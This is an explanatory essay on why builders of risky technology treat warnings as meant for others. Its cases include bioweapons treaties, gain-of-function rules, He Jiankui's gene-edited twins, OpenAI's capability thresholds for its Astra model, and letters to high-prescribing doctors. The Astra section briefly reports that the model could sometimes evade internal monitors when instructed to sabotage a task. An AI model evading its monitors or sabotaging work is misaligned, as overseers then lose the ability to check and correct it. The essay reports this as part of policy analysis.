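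The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a similar judgement about Germany. Bostrom and colleagues describe that he realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and so helped to start Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Some AI founders believe that fear of a worse rival justifies an exception for them. It can be a good reason, but Rotblat's case shows that a well-informed and well-meaning person can badly misjudge the rival.

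William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race*, which also discusses the Manhattan Project, recommends that a builder choose principles that would work even if she turned out to be wrong, and that help her find out whether racing to build a technology is justified or a "hubristic self-delusion". A builder following this advice might go ahead but gather good intelligence about her rivals, and commit in advance to stopping if they proved to be far behind. This would sacrifice less than an absolute rule if she is a real exception, but it relies on her to interpret the intelligence honestly.

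### A warning about "anyone"

A warning can also rule out exceptions by covering every builder. In its central sentence, which Lawfare quotes, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. Being more careful than its rivals wouldn't exempt a company, because the supposed danger lies in methods they all use. On the book's website, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* describes even the more cautious companies as "still reckless".

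On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, none of the 20 builders in the earlier example is safe. About six would still pass the test, and each could mistake her pass for evidence that she was the exception.

The sentence is a prediction, however, so a single exception would refute it. A rule against building could survive exceptions and still be wise if most attempts would end in disaster. A founder who thinks her company has a 20 percent chance of building it safely will reject the prediction and may then feel free to build, although an 80 percent chance of killing everyone would be an overwhelming reason not to.

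The wording also leaves one kind of exemption open. A *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong adds conditions that the book's title omits. The warning applies if someone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions and with anything close to current techniques. A company could claim that its new method is different enough to be exempt. Outsiders could at least examine that claim, which they can't do with a claim to have better motives.

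Universal wording has a practical advantage for governments. *Aligned to whom?*, another page on the book's website, argues that countries can agree to ban superintelligence without first agreeing on whose values it should serve. They also wouldn't need to settle disputes over which company deserved an exemption.

But such blunt wording may put off some of the people it describes. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* contrasts Yudkowsky and Soares with people who prefer moderate language because it keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky said that some people might be turned off, but that someone had to say what was happening.

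### Whether the advice was meant for you

General advice can be right for most people but wrong for the people who hear it. In *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander uses marriage as an example. Some people rush into it and would benefit from being told to take it more seriously, while others are trapped in abusive marriages and need to hear that divorce is acceptable. People who read blogs about the seriousness of marriage probably aren't the ones who rush into it. Alexander worries that social commentary in general mostly reaches the people who need it least.

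He suggests that readers ask whether about as many people need the opposite advice, and whether they themselves chose to be in the audience, for example by following a particular blog. If both are true, they should consider the opposite advice at least as seriously.

Warnings about technology may reach the wrong people in the same way. Suppose a field has 50 cautious builders and 50 incautious ones, and 80 percent of the cautious builders read a warning but only 20 percent of the incautious ones do. Then 40 of the 50 readers are cautious. A reader who knows nothing else about herself could reasonably conclude that there is an 80 percent chance she is already cautious. But the 10 incautious readers, who most need the warning, could reason the same way.

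Being cautious also doesn't make a project safe. Alexander says some advice applies to everybody, and nobody advises people to play more Russian roulette, because it is a bad idea for nearly everyone. A warning against a technology that could kill millions may be advice of this kind, since a reader who wrongly ignores it could do far more harm than one who wrongly obeys it. Reversing advice makes more sense when the warning is milder. A biologist who already hides harmless results for fear of misuse might do well to ignore an article urging scientists to publish less.

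Alexander makes an exception for feedback directed at someone personally. If an inspector visits a builder's laboratory and tells her the air filters don't work, she has no reason to wonder whether he meant somebody else.

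## Warnings that specify intent or expected effects

A builder can hardly think a warning is meant for somebody else when an inspector visits her laboratory and tells her that her air filters don't work. People who write warnings for a whole field can't visit everyone, but they can say which projects they mean by describing either what the builder is trying to do or what the project is likely to cause.

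### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 restricts biological agents and toxins according to their intended use. Its first article commits states never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep them in types and quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It can allow a laboratory to keep anthrax bacteria for making vaccines while banning the same bacteria in a warhead.

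The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works the same way. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. A chemical can be a weapon without being on any of the treaty's lists, which determine the chemicals that factories must declare and open to inspection.

This wording avoided two problems with relying on a list. First, a list goes out of date. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, weren't on the treaty's lists when someone used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the general definition already covered them. Second, a list bans a chemical's useful applications along with its harmful ones. Chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, is also used to make drinking water safe.

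The criterion also doesn't depend entirely on what people say about their motives. Suppose a laboratory needs ten grams of a toxin to test an antidote but has 50 kilograms in its freezer. Its director may sincerely say her purpose is peaceful, but the quantity has no peaceful justification.

The biological treaty also rules out the common excuse that a rival already has biological weapons. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in his *Introductory Note* on the treaty for the United Nations, explains that the phrase "never in any circumstances" means a state can't make its promise depend on what others do. A government that wants to be an exception can withdraw from the treaty if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must first explain those events to the other members and the Security Council.

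### What a test of intent misses

A test of intent doesn't stop people who lie about their intentions unless somebody checks. The Soviet Union introduced one of the two identical drafts of the biological weapons treaty in 1971, then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after it took effect. The treaty has no inspection system, and later negotiations to add one failed. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

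The test also doesn't stop dangerous work that people do for good reasons. As Tuzmukhamedov notes, the treaty never fully defines "peaceful purposes", and it doesn't ban research into defences against biological weapons. Scientists who make a virus more contagious to design a vaccine against it have a protective purpose, but the virus could still escape and infect people.

It is also hard to stop well-meaning builders by warning against bad intentions, because nearly everyone thinks well of their own motives. In 2017, two of Elon Musk's colleagues at OpenAI feared that he could become a dictator, but he would presumably have agreed at the time with a warning against "building AI to seize power."

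How much this matters depends on where the danger comes from. Imagine 100 projects, of which five have malicious builders and a 20 percent chance each of causing a disaster. The other 95 have well-meaning builders and a 2 percent chance each. The expected number of disasters is

5 × 20% + 95 × 2% = 1.0 + 1.9 = 2.9

A rule that stopped every malicious builder and nobody else would prevent only about a third of the expected disasters. If 30 of the 100 builders were malicious, the same rule would prevent 6 of the 7.4 expected disasters, or about 81 percent. Tests of intent therefore suit weapons, which few people make by accident, better than technologies whose builders mostly mean well.

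### Rules about what research is likely to produce

A rule about expected effects applies to a project based on what it could cause, whatever its builder wants. American policy on dual-use research took this approach in 2012. It covered research if people could reasonably anticipate that others could directly misuse the resulting knowledge or products to cause serious harm. Because of the word "reasonably", a scientist who foresaw no danger could still break the rule if a sensible colleague would have foreseen it.

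In 2024 the government combined this policy with a separate one on research that could make pathogens more likely to cause a pandemic. The combined policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, said in *White House Issues Executive Order on Improving the Safety and Security* (2025) that the order superseded its plans for applying the 2024 policy.

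In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House criticised the 2024 policy for relying on scientists to judge and report their own work. It claimed that researchers had used "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight, but gave no figures. The 2007 survey of life scientists described earlier suggests that some don't notice when their own work is dual-use, but it doesn't show that they were evading oversight.

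The order itself, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes:

- making an agent or toxin more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
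- re-creating an agent that has died out

The order covered research that would "seek or achieve" one of these outcomes and could have significant consequences for society. This wording left a gap. Suppose a biologist wants to know why a virus infects bats but not people, and her experiment could easily produce a version that infects both. She doesn't seek that outcome, so the definition would cover her experiment only once it had produced such a virus.

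The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026 and was released eight days later, nearly eleven months after the deadline. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that the policy also covers research with "a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes, which would include the bat experiment. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of only requiring extra review. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of agents, but this one can apply to any biological agent.

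In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) approves of this flexibility because no list could anticipate everything that biologists might do. Others worry that scientists won't know what the policy forbids. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, as saying that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

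Their concern is reasonable, because a vague rule about effects can stop harmless work as well as excuse dangerous work. Officials paused 40 projects under the order in 2025. Huxiu reports that about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects will stay paused under the new policy.

### Why an outside committee sees only part of the problem

Under the 2026 policy, scientists and their institutions must screen all their life-science research. An independent committee then reviews the projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Independent review is an improvement on letting funding agencies review the work they pay for. But the committee depends on scientists to recognise that their projects need review, and scientists have the same reasons as before to think that their projects don't need it.

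Imagine 1,000 projects, 50 of which are dangerous enough to stop. Suppose that scientists refer 70 percent of those 50 to the committee, as the 2007 survey might suggest, and that the committee stops 90 percent of the dangerous projects it sees. The share stopped is

0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

A perfect committee would raise the share of dangerous projects stopped to only 70 percent. If the original committee reviewed all 1,000 projects, it would stop 90 percent of the dangerous ones. Making sure that dangerous projects get reviewed is therefore more useful here than finding better reviewers.

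Reviewing every project would be expensive, but auditors could check a random tenth of the projects that scientists had cleared themselves. The auditors would find, on average, one or two of the 15 dangerous projects that scientists failed to refer. This would do little to reduce the danger directly, but repeated audits would show roughly how many dangerous projects scientists were missing, which the surveys couldn't do.

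Audits would also give scientists a reason to be honest. Scientists who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years, and the government can hold their employers responsible. These penalties matter only to people who want federal money. According to Huxiu, the government plans to propose a law covering privately funded research, but Congress would have to pass it.

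### How He Jiankui met the criteria in his own eyes

The case of He Jiankui, then a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, China, shows how a builder can read a conditional warning as permission. He used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA, to edit human embryos. Because these edits can pass to later generations, many scientists wanted a ban on starting pregnancies with edited embryos.

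In February 2017 a committee of the American National Academies declined to recommend a ban on heritable human genome editing. Its report said that trials "might be permitted" after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. The criteria included "credible" animal studies and "reliable" oversight. The committee called them "necessarily vague" because societies, doctors and patients would interpret them differently.

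Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* reports that in January 2017 He Jiankui told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving several safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, on 7 March, he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval to do it. He planned to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection.

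His application cited the Academies' report. According to MIT Technology Review, he told the hospital's ethics reviewers that the Academies had approved the idea of editing human embryos to treat serious disease "for the first time". The Academies advise on science and have no power to approve experiments. Their report also said heritable editing wasn't ready for human trials.

He began recruiting couples in which the husband had HIV. The first two met him on 10 June 2017 and agreed to take part, and six more followed. That July, he told a conference in New York State that scientists should go slowly because one failure could "kill the entire field", but he didn't mention that his own trial had begun.

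Some people learned of his plans and objected. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the Academies' report, spent at least half an hour in January 2018 telling him why the experiment was wrong, and assumed he had dissuaded him, not knowing that the trial was already under way. Others encouraged him or said nothing. A publicist who worked for He later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing.

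The news broke on 26 November 2018, a month after a woman in the trial had given birth to twin girls. At dinner that evening, the bioethicist Alta Charo, who also helped write the 2017 report, asked He Jiankui whether he understood the importance of the principles in that report and a similar British one. He answered, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

Scientific American's *Scientists Call for Do-Over for Rules on Creating “CRISPR Babies”* (2019) and Science provide enough detail to compare his case with the criteria.

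| What the 2017 report asked for | What He could point to | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| A compelling medical reason | Protection from HIV and the stigma attached to it | Sperm washing already prevents infection from the father, and people have other ways to avoid HIV later |
| Credible animal studies | His work on mice and monkeys | He had said in January 2017 that serious safety problems remained |
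| Reliable oversight | An approval form with seven signatures | A former director of his company chaired the committee, and the hospital later suspected forgery |
| Adequate informed consent | Signed forms and a meeting with witnesses | He sought consent himself and didn't fully explain the risks |

He had an answer for every box. A stricter judge would have rejected each one, but the criteria didn't specify who should judge them.

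The experiment also failed in its aim of protecting both twins from HIV. He reported that one of them didn't have the edit in both copies of the gene and so wouldn't be protected. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Whether the report was to blame

Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, argues that the Academies' committee helped to create the scandal by failing to set a clear enough limit. MIT Technology Review similarly argues that, despite the report's cautions, its main message was clearly that gene-edited children would eventually be acceptable if the aim was to treat or prevent serious illness. After the births became public, the Academies restated the conclusions that He Jiankui had used to justify his work.

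Members of the report's committee reject this criticism. Richard Hynes, who co-chaired it, said that He Jiankui "broke all the rules". Charo doubted that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. Another member, Sharon Terry, said the committee had feared that a moratorium would never end.

The authors are probably right that the report didn't give He the idea, because he was already presenting his research on editing CCR5 in January 2017, before it came out. But he cited the report in his application a month after its publication, so it wasn't just an excuse he came up with after the backlash. He thought citing it would help persuade the reviewers, and he couldn't have made that argument if there had been a moratorium. If someone forged the reviewers' signatures, however, he may not have needed to persuade them.

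We can't tell whether He believed that he had complied. His two public warnings suggest that he knew the arguments for caution well, and he may have thought that they applied to other scientists or that his own precautions were enough. In January 2019, he wrote to a colleague that he had "pushed too quickly" without talking openly to regulators, scientists and the public. That is an admission of fault, but it doesn't show what he believed in 2017.

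### Replacing vague criteria with ones outsiders can check

After the scandal, the Academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission to write clearer guidance. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who had worked on the 2017 report, told Scientific American that the first committee had focused on principles and the new one should focus on practical details. Its guidance would need to avoid subjective phrases such as "serious disease" and "reasonable alternatives" that a rogue scientist could use as an excuse.

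The commission's 2020 report said that nobody should try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make the intended change without causing unintended ones. Even then, the report said, the first uses should be limited to serious diseases caused by a single gene, and the edit should turn the harmful version of that gene into a common one known not to cause the disease.

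The report also replaced "reasonable alternatives" with numerical criteria. Couples would qualify if none of their embryos would be free of the disease. They could also qualify if they expected no more than 25 percent of their embryos to be free of it and had already been through at least one unsuccessful round of screening. The commission kept the word "serious" but defined it as causing severe illness or early death.

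He couldn't have claimed to meet these criteria. HIV is an infection, not a disease caused by a single gene, and he was disabling a healthy gene instead of repairing a harmful one. An outsider could establish both facts from a one-page description of the experiment, without knowing his motives or how careful he was.

Precise criteria have drawbacks. They would exclude a safe edit that protected children from a common infection, and they would need revision as the science improved. They also can't stop someone who is willing to ignore them. Hynes said of rogue scientists, "I don’t think you can make the door [to embryo editing] impossible," but it is possible to make it harder to get through.

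### Capability thresholds for AI

AI companies have tried to make their warnings precise by setting capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model might be able to do, and the company commits to certain precautions if the model can do it. The company can then test the model for that capability instead of arguing about whether AI in general is dangerous.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it through the work:

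- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected real-world systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor every use in which the model could operate software tools.

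On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a web browser's code. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

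OpenAI wrote the definition in April 2025, kept almost the same wording as Astra approached it, and then applied it to its own product, which is the opposite of believing itself exempt. Applying it required extra resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company might also want to advertise how powerful its model is, but it would have had less demanding ways to do so.

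### What the Astra finding changed

The finding affected how OpenAI developed and released Astra, but the model still came out two days later, on 3 September. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and added a monitoring system that can interrupt the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users may then have to review the action, while tasks run through OpenAI's developer interface stop.

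It is harder to say how much the threshold slowed OpenAI down. The company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. But it began tightening security after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before it suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI gives both the attack and the suspicion as reasons for the slowdown, so the threshold was not the only cause.

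OpenAI made both of the judgements the framework requires. It first decided that Astra was dangerous enough to be Critical, then that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. A company can therefore accept that a warning applies to its model and still go ahead because it trusts its own precautions. Builders can believe that their safeguards are good enough just as easily as they can believe that their model isn't dangerous.

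OpenAI did publish evidence for its second judgement. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 91.5 percent is enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

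1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

OpenAI has other safeguards, including filters and restrictions on suspicious accounts, so the actual risk should be lower. But the framework gives no maximum acceptable figure. Its test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is as open to interpretation as the Academies' "reliable oversight".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests, but that it was harder to monitor and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to sabotage a task. A sceptic could reasonably conclude from this document that OpenAI should have waited.

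The thresholds also involve more judgement than they seem to. OpenAI concluded that Astra wasn't Critical in biology because it scored below the company's provisional thresholds on four tests. One test involved predicting how well variants of a virus's outer shell would work. Astra scored 0.528, and the threshold was 0.600, a figure OpenAI had chosen with advice from internal and external experts. The company admits that setting thresholds for the three newer tests was difficult, and it expects to change its methods as it learns more.

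### Who decides, and who can change the rules

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final decision. Under the framework, the group can't block a decision by delaying it. The board can reverse the decision, which is a real check, but the board is also part of OpenAI.

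OpenAI can also rewrite the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 version dropped an earlier promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". The new version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, find that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but they still allow OpenAI to argue that someone else will do it anyway, an argument that the Biological Weapons Convention excludes.

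In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, it still said it would revise the framework later. A rule gives weak protection against its author's optimism if the author expects to revise it before it matters.

Thresholds also tend to take effect late. A biologist can submit a proposal for review before she handles a virus, but OpenAI learned what Astra could do only after it had built the model. By then, it had spent the money and wanted to release the model.

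### Letting outsiders judge

None of these rules works well if the builder alone decides whether she has broken it. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention use similar tests of purpose, but the chemical treaty handles this problem better because a government has to convince somebody else that it has passed. An international organisation inspects declared sites, and members can request inspections of other sites.

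OpenAI's framework makes most outside testing optional. The company brings in independent evaluators if it thinks a release deserves deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. For Astra, it said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations. This is better than the company testing by itself, but a company that is too confident about a model may also be too confident to ask for a second opinion. Requiring outside tests for every model near a threshold would avoid this problem if someone outside the company decided which models were near it.

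The independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could find problems that a builder missed or didn't want to mention. They could examine early test results and hear objections that staff raised before a release, instead of only reading the system card afterwards. But access doesn't give them the power to delay a release. If they can only advise the chief executive, they will be in much the same position as the Safety Advisory Group.

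He Jiankui's case shows a weakness in outside review as well as in vague criteria. On paper, an ethics committee at a hospital he didn't run had approved his experiment. The hospital later claimed that the committee had never met to discuss it, and anyone who had asked the hospital directly might have been told this earlier. An assessor's verdict is therefore more reliable when the assessor, rather than the builder, publishes it, and when the builder had no part in choosing the assessor.

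Independent assessors can make mistakes too, including stopping safe work. They don't lose a grant or a product when they reject a project, and the public may blame them if they approve one and something goes wrong. The scientists with paused tuberculosis projects could reasonably ask for a written explanation, a deadline for a decision and a chance to appeal. Those protections would also make it easier for builders to accept an outsider's unfavourable judgement.

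## Warnings addressed to specific actors

When an outside assessor reports a fault to the builder responsible, the builder knows the warning is meant for her but can still think the assessor is wrong. Warnings addressed to specific people or companies should therefore be easier for builders to apply to themselves, but may be harder for them to believe.

### Adding the reader's name or details

In *Personalization of warning signs* (1994), Wogalter, Racicot and colleagues asked people to do a chemistry task near an electronic sign with an instruction to wear protective equipment. The sign showed some participants their own name and others the word "CAUTION". More of those who saw their name put the equipment on. Making the text move did not affect how many people did so.

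Wogalter and colleagues think that putting a person's name on a warning sign helped because people notice their own names and because the name shows whom the sign is for. They had set out to explain why people obey a prominent sign less often than the same warning printed in their instructions, possibly because they assume the sign is for somebody else. Researchers could test the two explanations by greeting each participant by name next to an impersonal warning. If that worked as well as putting the name in the warning, the name was probably only attracting attention.

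However, the participants had no reason to resist putting on goggles, which takes a few seconds, whereas a builder has many reasons to resist a letter that asks her by name to abandon her project.

Health campaigners often tailor the whole message to the reader's habits, beliefs or risk factors. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) combined 57 studies of such messages in print, with 58,454 participants. The correlation between getting a tailored message and changing one's behaviour was 0.074. At that size, someone who got a tailored message would do better than someone in the comparison group about 54 times in 100.

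*Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (2023) reviewed trials with people who had long-term illnesses or were at risk of them. Tailored messages increased exercise by 0.29 standard deviations compared with no message, but by only 0.16 compared with general health information. Much of the benefit of tailored messages may therefore come from giving people any information at all. However, the two comparisons came from different trials, and many of the trials had a substantial risk of bias.

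The benefits also tend to fade. *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) combined 88 programmes on smoking, exercise, diet and breast cancer screening, and found that the effects shrank after the programmes ended. Programmes that reassessed people and updated their messages did better over time than those that assessed them once. Similarly, an inspector who returns to a laboratory every few months may achieve more than one who sends a single detailed report.

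### Telling people their own risk

A tailored message can include an estimate of the reader's own risk, which seems the most direct way to correct someone's belief that they are exempt. Kreuter and Strecher (*Changing Inaccurate Perceptions of Health Risk*, 1995) asked 1,317 patients how likely they thought they were to have a heart attack, a stroke, cancer or a car crash. They calculated each patient's risk from a health questionnaire, gave a random selection of patients their results, and asked everyone again six months later.

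After getting feedback on their risks, patients who had underestimated their risk of a stroke raised their estimates, and those who had overestimated their risk of cancer lowered theirs. But the feedback didn't change what patients thought about heart attacks or car crashes. Like drivers, builders of dangerous technology tend to feel in control of the danger, so an unfavourable estimate may not change their minds either.

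People may also refuse to believe an estimate of their own risk. In 2004, Weinstein and colleagues had 353 members of an American health plan use a computer program that estimated their chance of getting colon cancer in the next 20 years. About half didn't accept the result as correct. The participants' average estimates became more accurate, but the people who had seen their scores were no better than the others at judging who was at higher or lower risk.

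Self-protection can't explain most of this, because most participants had greatly overestimated their risk, so the program was giving them good news. *Pre-Feedback Risk Expectancies and Reception of Low-Risk Health Feedback* (Gamp and Renner, 2016) reports that 44 percent still thought their risk was higher than the program's figure.

To study why people reject good news, Gamp and Renner invented an illness, "Tucson Chronic Fatigue Syndrome", and a questionnaire that supposedly predicted it. They asked 187 people how likely they were to get it, then told each, at random, that the chance was 28 or 38 percent. Among those told 28 percent, people who had expected a higher figure rated their risk at 4.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.6 for people who had expected a lower one. A second experiment with 565 people had similar results.

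These participants were right to be sceptical, since the figures were fake. But the experiments suggest that people judge feedback partly by whether it matches what they expected. Gamp and Renner also describe strong evidence that people accept bad news about their health less readily than good news. A builder who is sure her laboratory is safe would find an inspector's warning both unexpected and unwelcome, which gives her two reasons to reject it.

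### Letters to doctors

Doctors who overprescribe resemble builders of dangerous technology more than patients do, because doctors are skilled professionals whose decisions can harm others. Unnecessary antibiotics help bacteria evolve resistance, which makes infections harder to treat for everyone. Doctors have often heard this warning, but each can believe that their own prescriptions are necessary.

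In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to the doctors in 791 general practices that prescribed antibiotics at a higher rate than 80 percent of practices in their area. She told them so, and suggested three things they could do about it:

- advise patients on how to look after themselves
- give them a prescription to use only if they don't get better
- discuss the problem with colleagues

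Another 790 practices with similarly high rates got no letter. *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) compared the two groups over the next six months. Practices that got the letter prescribed 3.3 percent less, or about 73,000 fewer prescriptions. Printing and posting the letters cost £4,335, about six pence for each prescription avoided. The effect showed no sign of fading during the six months.

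The same trial also tested a general campaign. In December, the researchers divided the practices at random again and gave half of them posters and leaflets discouraging patients from asking for unnecessary antibiotics. These had no significant effect, and in the first month practices with the posters prescribed slightly more. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of a general and a targeted warning, and the targeted one worked better. But the posters were for patients and the letters for doctors, so the result may show only that it is better to address the prescriber.

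The letters were less effective in practices with more patients. The published data covered whole practices, not individual doctors, so a doctor in a large practice could more easily assume that her colleagues were responsible for the high figure. If that is the reason, a warning to a company with thousands of employees may need to name a team or manager.

The Chief Medical Officer tried a different message in March 2018. She wrote to practices outside the top fifth whose prescribing had risen by more than 4 percent in a year, and told them that 80 percent of practices had reduced their prescribing or kept it steady. Researchers compared 448 practices that got this letter with 472 that didn't, and found no effect.

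Doctors in these practices may have known that they weren't among the highest prescribers and so weren't worried. At a workshop on feedback, doctors said they care about being outliers and are comfortable in the middle. A laboratory director who learns that her accident rate has risen could similarly reassure herself that other laboratories still have higher rates.

American researchers have tried similar letters with doctors whose patients use Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In an early trial, Sacarny, Yokum, Finkelstein and Agrawal wrote to doctors who prescribed far more opioids and other controlled drugs than their peers. The letters had no detectable effect.

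A later trial concerned quetiapine, an antipsychotic that can harm elderly patients. *Effect of Peer Comparison Letters for High-Volume Primary Care Prescribers of Quetiapine* (Sacarny, Barnett et al., 2018) studied the 5,055 family doctors and other primary care clinicians who prescribed the most quetiapine. Half got three letters saying that they prescribed more than their peers, and the rest got a placebo letter (HealthDay News, 2018). *Reducing Inappropriate Prescribing* (Sacarny, 2018) reports that the letters reduced prescribing by 11.1 percent over nine months and 15.6 percent over two years.

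Prescribing fell more for patients who had little medical reason to take the drug than for those who met the guidelines. This is encouraging, because a warning that merely frightened doctors might have led them to cut necessary prescriptions just as much. OES, a US government office that evaluates policies, detected no harm to patients.

| Who got the letter | What they learned | Change in prescribing |
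|---|---|---|
| English practices with high antibiotic rates | They prescribed more than 80% of local practices | 3.3% lower over six months |
| English practices with rising antibiotic rates | They were in the minority whose rates had risen | No detectable effect |
| American doctors who prescribed many controlled drugs | They prescribed far more than their peers | No detectable effect |
| American doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine | They prescribed more than their peers and were under review | 11.1% lower over nine months |

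Telling professionals about their own conduct worked in two of four trials, and even in those two most of the behaviour didn't change. These doctors could also comply gradually, by writing one fewer prescription, while a builder may have to choose between finishing a project and dropping it.

### Being named and being punished

The quetiapine letters told doctors they were under review, so doctors may have changed their prescribing because they feared an investigation, not because the comparison embarrassed them. The English letters threatened no penalty and still worked, which suggests that a comparison can have some effect by itself. But we can't find the threat's effect by subtracting 3.3 from 11.1, because the trials also differed in the drug, the health system and the number of letters.

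To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign high prescribers to four groups. One group would get a comparison with their peers, one a notice of review, one both, and one neither.

Research on companies comes closer to separating the effect of publicity from that of punishment. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about workplaces it had fined above a cutoff, usually about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. The employers had broken similar rules and faced similar fines, so the main difference was that OSHA publicised some of them.

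After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need another 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Most of this improvement came from employers that OSHA hadn't named. They may have feared being named in the newspaper themselves, or realised that inspectors were fining businesses like theirs. A campaign group can't fine anybody, so its press releases might achieve much less. The employers also knew which safety rules they had to follow, while a builder who reads that a rival's technology is dangerous may not know what to fix.

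### What the mirror life warning achieved

A warning can also reach specific people without naming them if very few people do the work it describes. Living things build proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the mirror image of each. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, and most viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it escaped and found enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants.

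In December 2024, 38 scientists set out these dangers in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They didn't object to research on individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

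Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who co-wrote the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave up that goal after studying the risks. Her decision makes it harder for readers to believe that the warning came from people who didn't understand the work, or that it applied only to careless laboratories.

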